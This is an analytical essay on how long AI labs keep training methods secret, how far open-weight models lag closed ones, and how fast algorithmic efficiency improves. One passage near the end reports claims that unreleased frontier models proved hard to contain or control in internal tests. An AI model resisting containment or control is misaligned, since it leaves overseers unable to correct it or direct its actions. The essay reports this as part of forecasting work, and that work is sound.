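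Outsiders could work out a good deal from the leak. Understanding AI used OpenAI's papers and hiring to correctly guess that Q* combined language models with reinforcement learning. It also expected a search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with software exploring a tree of partial solutions and deleting the bad branches. It considered a simpler option, in which the model backtracks by writing more text, but judged that this would not scale well. OpenAI later described its reasoning models as working in much the way of that simpler option, so someone who had copied the guess would have been working on the right problem with a harder method.

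OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024) confirmed that Strawberry was its internal name. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. One chart showed accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rising steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning. Another showed it rising with the time the model spent on each answer. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12% of the exam's problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

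OpenAI did not describe o1's training algorithm, tasks, rewards or amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead, giving "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. Rivals could have trained directly on the raw text. But the general idea was clear at launch, when Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick that people had used for two years.

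Other companies had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Buck has heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the method. If these rumours are true, OpenAI kept its lead mainly because no other lab had worked hard enough on an idea within its reach.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, and a paper on how it was trained. DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm, GRPO, so outsiders now had the algorithm, the recipe and a finished model to study. The paper also showed how to distill R1's reasoning ability into smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. That is about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. On AIME problems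 R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Small groups could therefore have a decent reasoning model without doing large-scale reinforcement learning, although Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

OpenAI therefore had the method for about fourteen months before it revealed the idea, and about eighteen months before outsiders had a full recipe. Buck's figure of ten months for the secret is best read as a minimum, because it runs from the leak in November 2023, when the project already existed, to the release of o1.

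### AlphaFold 2

Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published the method. DeepMind showed the system's results in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that other scientists have measured but not yet made public. Outsiders learned that the system predicted a shape directly from a set of related protein sequences and that it used attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. They did not know the detailed architecture, what the training optimised, or the tricks that made it work well.

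An academic team used those facts to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the day the AlphaFold 2 paper came out. Epoch AI estimates from the published charts that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. The score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half of what DeepMind used.

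The copiers got most of the way in seven months, and the remaining ten-point gap came from details that DeepMind had withheld. DeepMind therefore kept part of its lead in methods until its paper appeared. Copying was also easier here than it would be for a frontier language model, which now takes thousands of times as much compute, so few academic teams could do the same with one.

### Why some secrets lasted longer than others

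The method behind o1 was hard to hide once OpenAI put the model on sale. Users could see it take longer over hard problems and get more of them right, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to advertise why. A finished model gives little direct sign of how many tokens it was trained on, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the Chinchilla rule for years without revealing it through their products. The public learned the rule only because DeepMind chose to publish it.

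Labs can probably keep efficiency methods secret for longer than methods that give a model a new kind of ability. When a lab halves the compute needed for training, customers see a somewhat better model or a lower price, and either could have other causes. This matters for estimates of effective compute, because the methods that increase it are often the hardest to detect from a product.

Some methods also take more than knowledge to reproduce. DeepMind trained hundreds of models to find the Chinchilla rule, but anyone who read the paper could apply it without extra compute. Reasoning needed a strong base model and a moderate amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and that OpenAI used perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, but the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after that. AlphaFold 2 needed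 64 chips and people who understood proteins. Matching GPT-4 took a large training run and a good deal of unpublished know-how, and open-weight developers needed far longer to do it than to reproduce reasoning.

The number of labs that share a secret also matters. Three labs seem to have had the Chinchilla rule before the public did, so it gave none of them much advantage over the other two, though all three were ahead of everyone else. OpenAI seems to have been the only lab with a reasoning method for more than a year. An outsider who compares the leading labs with one another would notice OpenAI's lead but could miss the one the three labs shared.

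### The secrets that are missing

Cloutier and colleagues write that "Nothing stays secret forever", and that the only question is how long other labs take to catch up. This is fair for the breakthroughs they discuss. But a list of former secrets can't include any that are still secret, so it can't show that all secrets come out or give an unbiased estimate of how long they last.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a lab finds ten methods in January 2030. Five become public after six months, three after two years and two after five years. Someone who counts in January 2031 finds five former secrets, which lasted six months on average. Two years later the count is eight and the average is about 13 months. By 2035 all ten are public and the average is 22 months. The first estimate was too low by a factor of nearly four, although every date in it was correct.

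According to Buck, outsiders still know very little about how labs train a model's character, and not enough about how they train their best reasoning models.

Failures are even harder for outsiders to see, because no product reveals them. Buck thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Rivals who don't know this may use a great deal of compute finding it out.

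Sometimes a lab announces a result but not the method. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the company did not answer questions about the model's design, its training data or the cost per problem. An OpenAI researcher told TechCrunch that the company had new reinforcement-learning techniques for skills that are hard to check automatically, which describes the techniques' purpose but not how they work. Four months later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, the model was still unreleased. A case like this can't go in the table until someone describes the method, so the table leaves out secrets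 that are still being kept, including any that will last a long time.

Estimated start dates also tend to change. In late 2023, public evidence suggested that OpenAI's reasoning breakthrough was weeks or months old. In 2026, Pachocki's account moved its start back to the middle of 2023. When insiders talk, they usually reveal that the work began earlier than outsiders thought, so estimates of how long a method stayed secret grow even after it becomes public.

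The famous examples may, on the other hand, overstate how long a typical secret lasts. People remember the reasoning breakthrough because it changed the field, but no one keeps a list of the small improvements that several labs found independently and published within weeks. Shorter delays for typical secrets are limited comfort to a forecaster, though, because a few large methods can account for much of a lab's lead.

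## How far behind are public models and methods now?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed models on sale. The lag was three or four months on most broad indexes, and usually longer on tests of cybersecurity and tests with secret questions. Outsiders can estimate the labs' lead in methods only roughly, from the open-model lag and what little insiders disclose. The labs also have models that the public can't use yet, and evidence grew during 2026 that some of these are much stronger than anything on sale.

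### Broad indexes

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 3 months, or about 7 points, behind the state of the art. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the comparison for January to May 2026 and found a lag of 4 months, or 8 points. The change is small, and scores shift between editions of the index. OpenAI's o3, for example, had 144 points in the October data and 147 in May.

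A gap of eight points is large for a lag of four months. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is probably partly because Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, and the scores are quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, has a score of 159.4, with an interval of 156 to 167. The intervals overlap even though the scores are nearly eight points apart. An analyst who uses only the lag in months could therefore think open models are closer than they are.

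*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a closed model on sale first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

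A model's lag is thus smallest on the day it is released. Suppose open-weight developers release a new leading model every three months, and each is two months behind on its first day. The lag then grows from two months to five before the next release, and averages three and a half. Quoting only the release-day figures would make open models look six weeks closer than they are on average.

*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a similar figure from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could do tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reached that level about 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its comparison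 assumes that users reach them through a hosting company. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so few people who download it can run it. The best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 below.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a much longer lag than Epoch AI did. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks from five domains and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Its method borrows from item response theory, which is used in exam marking to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI's estimate may be longer partly because it judged a single developer's model, whereas Epoch AI uses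 whichever open-weight model is best on each day.

Gaps in index points can also change because the index changes its tests, even if the models stay the same. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Kimi scored 47, 18 points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was a better model than Opus 5.5, but Kimi's score had also dropped by eight points because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Raschka used a separate index to avoid this problem.

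### How long open models take to match a breakthrough

Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open models take to match the closed model that began a new era. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose benchmarks to suit each. They scaled the results on each benchmark so that the era's best was 100, then averaged them across benchmarks.

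In the reasoning era, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks such as fixing software, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that in each new era, open models catch up in about half the time they took in the previous one.

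That may be too neat. A fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, but a fall from 8.5 to 6 is less than a third, and GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Three eras give only two ratios, and both depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the index Raschka used, the first version of R1 had already matched a closed model from 130 days earlier. o1-preview came out exactly 130 days before R1, so open models took 4.3 months to match it on that index and 8.5 months on another set of tests.

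Public models can also catch up with an old model faster without getting closer to the newest one. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 days before that.

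### Private tests and cybersecurity

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on similar tasks, or by failing to remove the benchmark's questions from its training data. Both are harder when the questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open models matched closed models from 4 to 6 months earlier on the nine public tests, but only those from 8 to 10 months earlier on the eight private ones. The gap is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score, measured at several scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown.

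Some of the difference between public and private test results may come from how testers run them. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck. Still, public tests plausibly favour open models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, yet they prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks.

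Governments pay particular attention to cybersecurity, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks that the model must break into unaided. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

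AISI warned, however, that its result could not show whether open models would match the next closed models as quickly. GLM-5.2 had come close to models from February 2026, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next version, 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. The two organisations used different tests, so the rise from 4–7 months to 6–7 months may not be real. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that developers are less likely to have trained for.

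Three to five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for everyday coding or question answering. Six to ten months seems safer for capabilities that developers don't specifically train for, or that are hard to practise on public tests.

### The open-model lag is neither a ceiling nor a floor on the method lead

The open-model lag is an imperfect measure of the labs' lead in methods. Open-weight developers have less compute than the labs, which lengthens the lag, but they also learn from the labs' models, which shortens it.

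Distillation makes open models look closer to the leading labs' models, because it copies abilities without revealing the methods behind them. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. It also reports an estimate that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine if the closed labs' new defences against distillation work. If that estimate is right, distillation now makes the gap look three to six months shorter.

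A shortage of compute lengthens the open-model lag, even when developers know as much about training as they did before. The US has tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result. Over a longer period, the shortage can also slow progress on methods. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that a lack of compute leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. Qian adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

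Epoch AI's estimates for two models show how hard it is to separate these effects. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and it has 148 points on the ECI to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25. If both are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute:

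6.6 × 10^25 ÷ 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 11.

Taken at face value, this implies that Moonshot's methods in early 2026 were about ten times as efficient as those OpenAI used the previous summer. Some of that gap may be real, because published methods improve over half a year and Moonshot may have found good ones of its own. But if Moonshot trained on the outputs of stronger models, its compute total leaves out the compute that went into those models, and the comparison is weak evidence about who has the better methods.

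A four-month lag could therefore mean that the leading labs are a year ahead in methods, with distillation hiding most of that lead. It could also mean that they are barely ahead in methods, if the open-weight developer has the same recipe but too few chips to use it at the same scale.

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier lab and a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next n months. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful in making AI go well if n were 2.5, and the median view among the lab employees Buck asked was similar.

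This differs from the method lead for several reasons. Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and often talks to people at the labs, so someone who relies on published papers would learn more from the job. An employee also learns mainly about one company, and doesn't learn everything about it. Buck thinks that taking a technical job at a company closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and its chief executive.

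The estimate also weights information by how useful it is for safety. Buck considers three areas: safety work and company attitudes, the abilities of new models, and algorithms and architecture. Algorithms and architecture come last because Buck thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 has mattered much for understanding alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). A secret that doubled a lab's effective compute could therefore count for little in this estimate, even if it mattered a lot for forecasting capabilities.

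So the 2.5-month figure is consistent with OpenAI keeping its reasoning method to itself for a year or more. A typical piece of inside information loses its value quickly, but a few pieces stay valuable for a long time. For an ordinary reader of public research who wants to forecast capabilities, 2.5 months is probably too low. Buck admits the figure is a guess and would like somebody to survey lab staff properly.

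### Claude Mythos and the release delay

Even a perfect measure of the open-model lag would compare open models only with models on sale, and in 2026 the strongest models were often not for sale. Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented case. The dates below come from several sources, and three are approximate.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
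| Mid-February | Mythos finishes training, if the assumption by Cloutier and colleagues is right |
| Around early March | Anthropic's staff start to use Mythos |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and publishes test results, but does not release the model to the public |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| About 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |

The March date follows from a footnote by Buck and Anders, who write that Anthropic published its test results one month after it deployed the model internally. The public could first use a model of this class 114 days after the assumed end of training, about three months after internal deployment, and nine weeks after the announcement. During those nine weeks, outsiders could read test results but couldn't try the model.

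Amazon's Ergo then reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Counting from the assumed end of Mythos's training adds 114 days, so comparable ability appeared in an American open-weight model after 289 days, or about nine and a half months. This estimate assumes that Fable 5 is the public form of Mythos. If Anthropic improved the model substantially between February and June, the true figure is smaller.

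Mythos was also unusually good for its date. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, with internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Before Mythos Preview, its models had improved along a nearly straight line at about 15.7 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads Anthropic's chart as giving Opus 4.6 about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old rate, those eight points would have taken

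8 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years,

or about six months, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's fitted trend line gives a larger jump. If the trend changes at Opus 4.6, the new slope is 67.4 points a year, which is 4.28 times the old one, so two months at the new rate are worth about 8.6 months at the old one. Mythos Preview was therefore four to six and a half months ahead of where the old trend would have put Anthropic in April.

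The steeper slope depends almost entirely on one model and on the date Anthropic chose to announce it. If the trend changes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope rises by a factor of only 1.86. Forecasting AI Futures says that the jump was probably an outlier and that Anthropic may tune its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. But AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and also saw an exceptional jump, at least in cybersecurity.

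Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. Someone who tracked only the models Anthropic had on sale would have seen steady progress that April and no jump.

Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, without significant help from AI. It told outside reviewers more but declined to publish the details because they were "research-sensitive". This is unusually direct evidence of a private method, since a company rarely says it is keeping an important advance secret. It is still unclear how much of the jump came from that advance, and so reflects a lead in methods, and how much came from extra compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly on the industry's long-run trend for a model of its date, but it could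 still have been a big step up for Anthropic.

### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

The delay may have lengthened since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

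"Far more powerful" is hard to convert into a lead in months, because the article gives no test scores for the unreleased models and no dates for when they finished training. The sources are anonymous, and people who want their company to slow down have some reason to stress how far its models have come. But neither company disputed the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

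Public results also support the claim that unreleased models are strong. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. Results like these show that a lab had an ability by a certain date, though it may have had it for some time before.

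Safety delays may also last longer than the delays Buck expected competition to keep short. A company loses customers every week it delays a release for ordinary testing, which gives it a strong reason to finish. But if it believes its model is unsafe, it has to wait until it solves the problem or accepts more risk, and Mills's sources say that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. So the 114 days for Mythos may be a poor guide to the next delay.

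A model that a company never sells won't appear in a comparison like Raschka's. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the scores on the chart earlier with private models. Open-weight developers could therefore match every model on sale and still be far behind the models that the labs use themselves.

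## How much of a lab's lead comes from its methods rather than its compute?

Between 2023 and early 2025 the best models improved mainly because companies trained them with far more compute. Better methods did more for small models, some of which came to match models trained with fifty times the compute. One lab's lead in methods is harder to estimate, because labs rarely disclose the training compute of closed models and outsiders disagree widely about how fast methods improve.

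### The MIT study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt to separate the two. These MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had an estimate of the training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They then fitted this equation:

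ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period + company + model.

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 1.7 at 85%. Log-odds suit test scores because the last few points before 100% are the hardest to gain.

The compute term adds 0.789 for a tenfold increase in training compute, enough to lift a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term is the same for all models released in the same stretch of nine months to a year, and it represents progress that every developer shares. The company term is the same for all of one company's models and represents its "secret sauce", measured relative to small developers. The model term is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

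To convert an effect into compute, one divides it by 0.789 and raises 10 to that power. Models from the last period have a period effect of 0.692, so

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times the compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared methods improved by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in score, and the company that made the model explained 14 to 18%. Progress shared across companies explained less than a tenth, and nearly half was unexplained. Even models from the same company varied greatly in how efficiently they turned compute into score. After allowing for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a benchmark of hard maths problems the spread was 186-fold, perhaps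 because some developers had trained specially for maths.

Mertens and colleagues then looked at changes over the period in the best model and in the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The table breaks down both changes in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
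| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The study estimates that OpenAI used about 5,000 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as Meta used for Llama 2 70B. That alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, close to the 80 to 90% the study reports for the frontier. For the small models, by contrast, compute fell fifty-fold, and company methods and shared progress made up the difference in about equal parts.

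### What it shows about the leading labs

The figure of 80 to 90% describes progress over two years, not one lab's lead over its rivals. Suppose a lab has methods four times as efficient as a rival's and ten times the compute. On a log scale, methods account for 0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 38%, of its advantage in effective compute. With the same methods and 5,000 times the compute, the share would be only 14%. Compute dominates the comparison of Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 because they are so far apart in compute, whereas labs competing at the same time are much closer.

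The study's estimates are also least certain for the companies that matter most. The company effect for OpenAI is 0.805, which converts to methods about 10 times as efficient as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek and 60.5 times for Microsoft. But the standard error on OpenAI's effect is 0.692. Holding the slope fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fifth as efficient as small developers to about 550 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. The firm evidence that company methods matter comes from developers such as Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Alibaba.

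Some of the uncertainty comes from the compute figures. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues took the figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that they are very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. A year after GPT-4.5 came out, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said only that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used a tenth of the compute they estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from +2.9 to about +2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much more efficient.

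They checked this by repeating the analysis without those 16 models. The best model at the end is then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute still comes out as the main cause of the gain. But this version has a problem of its own. The study calculates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek gave it 671 billion parameters and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

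6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the study's figure of 10^25.8. Each token uses only 37 billion of the parameters, though, so the true total is nearer 3.3 × 10^24. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute explains about 0.5 of the rise in log-odds since Llama 2, where the study has 1.5. The whole rise is 1.8, going by the two scores (the study prints 2.5). In this comparison, then, most of the gain would come from something other than compute. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data could also change the slope, so only a full rerun would settle it.

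The equation also gives each company a single effect for all 30 months. If a lab had no advantage in the first half of the period and a tenfold advantage in the second, the equation would give it roughly a threefold advantage throughout, which is far too low for a forecast of what the lab can do now. Mertens and colleagues say they had too few models to let company effects change over time.

The study's data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the researchers couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Since March 2025 the labs have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, and the study can't show how much private methods matter in that work.

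Finally, the company effect covers everything that makes a company's models better for a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, engineering and teacher models, which are stronger models that a company distils from. A company that distils from another company's model therefore gets credit for the other company's secret methods.

### How fast methods improve

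Converting a lead in months into an advantage in compute requires knowing the rate of software progress. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI collects the published estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error ranges.

Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute required fell. They usually have only a handful of models for each level, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

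Other researchers fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on one capability scale and used

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models that differed only in size, and Meta had trained each generation of Llama in several sizes with the same recipe. Three generations gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was

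e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k. With the value from Llama 2 alone, the gain is 4× a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 alone, it is 20×. Following the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable gives 9×.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most widely used figure, 3× a year, for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho, who worked on that paper, now points out that its model wrongly assumes all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption of equal methods is a particular problem for studying a lab's lead in methods, because it sets that lead to zero.

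*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the agreement between separate measurements as some reassurance. The compute needed for pre-training has halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7× reduction each year, and algorithmic improvements have cut the price of running models by about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the agreement is a coincidence. On this view, the pre-training figure mostly reflects a few old inventions that help more as models grow, and prices fall because companies distil ever better large models into small ones.

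A December 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, which Ho includes in the list, is much higher. Scher measured how quickly developers caught up with earlier models at each level of Artificial Analysis's index between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with the most models was about 60×. One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Their developers probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks much more efficient next to them. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, so those two models explain only part of the result. A worse problem is that the rates for single levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, and newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index.

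| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| The most capable models, on a combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The most efficient models, on the same scale | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Catching up with earlier models (Scher's overall guess) | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| All training, including post-training (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |

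Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess of 10× could change from one day to the next. Progress of several times a year still seems likely, because quite different ways of estimating it give figures in that range. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge benchmark with about the same training compute, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. The estimates also tend to miss gains from post-training. Ho cites one study that found early reasoning models' gains on some benchmarks were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

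Ho's annual range of 2× to 50× becomes 1.4× to 7× over six months, with a middle value of 3.2×. Scher's numbers are a poor guide to how much a lab gains from six months of secret work, because catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

These rates look strange over longer periods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but as Ho says, the two models don't look that different.

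Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used different amounts of compute to train Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The models were small, with at most 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP in the first version of the paper, and from 7.9× to 29× in the revised version. They also removed newer components from a Transformer, such as its way of marking the position of each token. Most of these saved less than a factor of two in compute, and the savings stayed about the same at every scale they tried.

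They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale they estimate gains of 352× from the Transformer, 3.7× from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6× from everything else, which multiply to about 3,400×. On a log scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of the gains over a similar period because it treated the Transformer's advantage as a fixed 7×.

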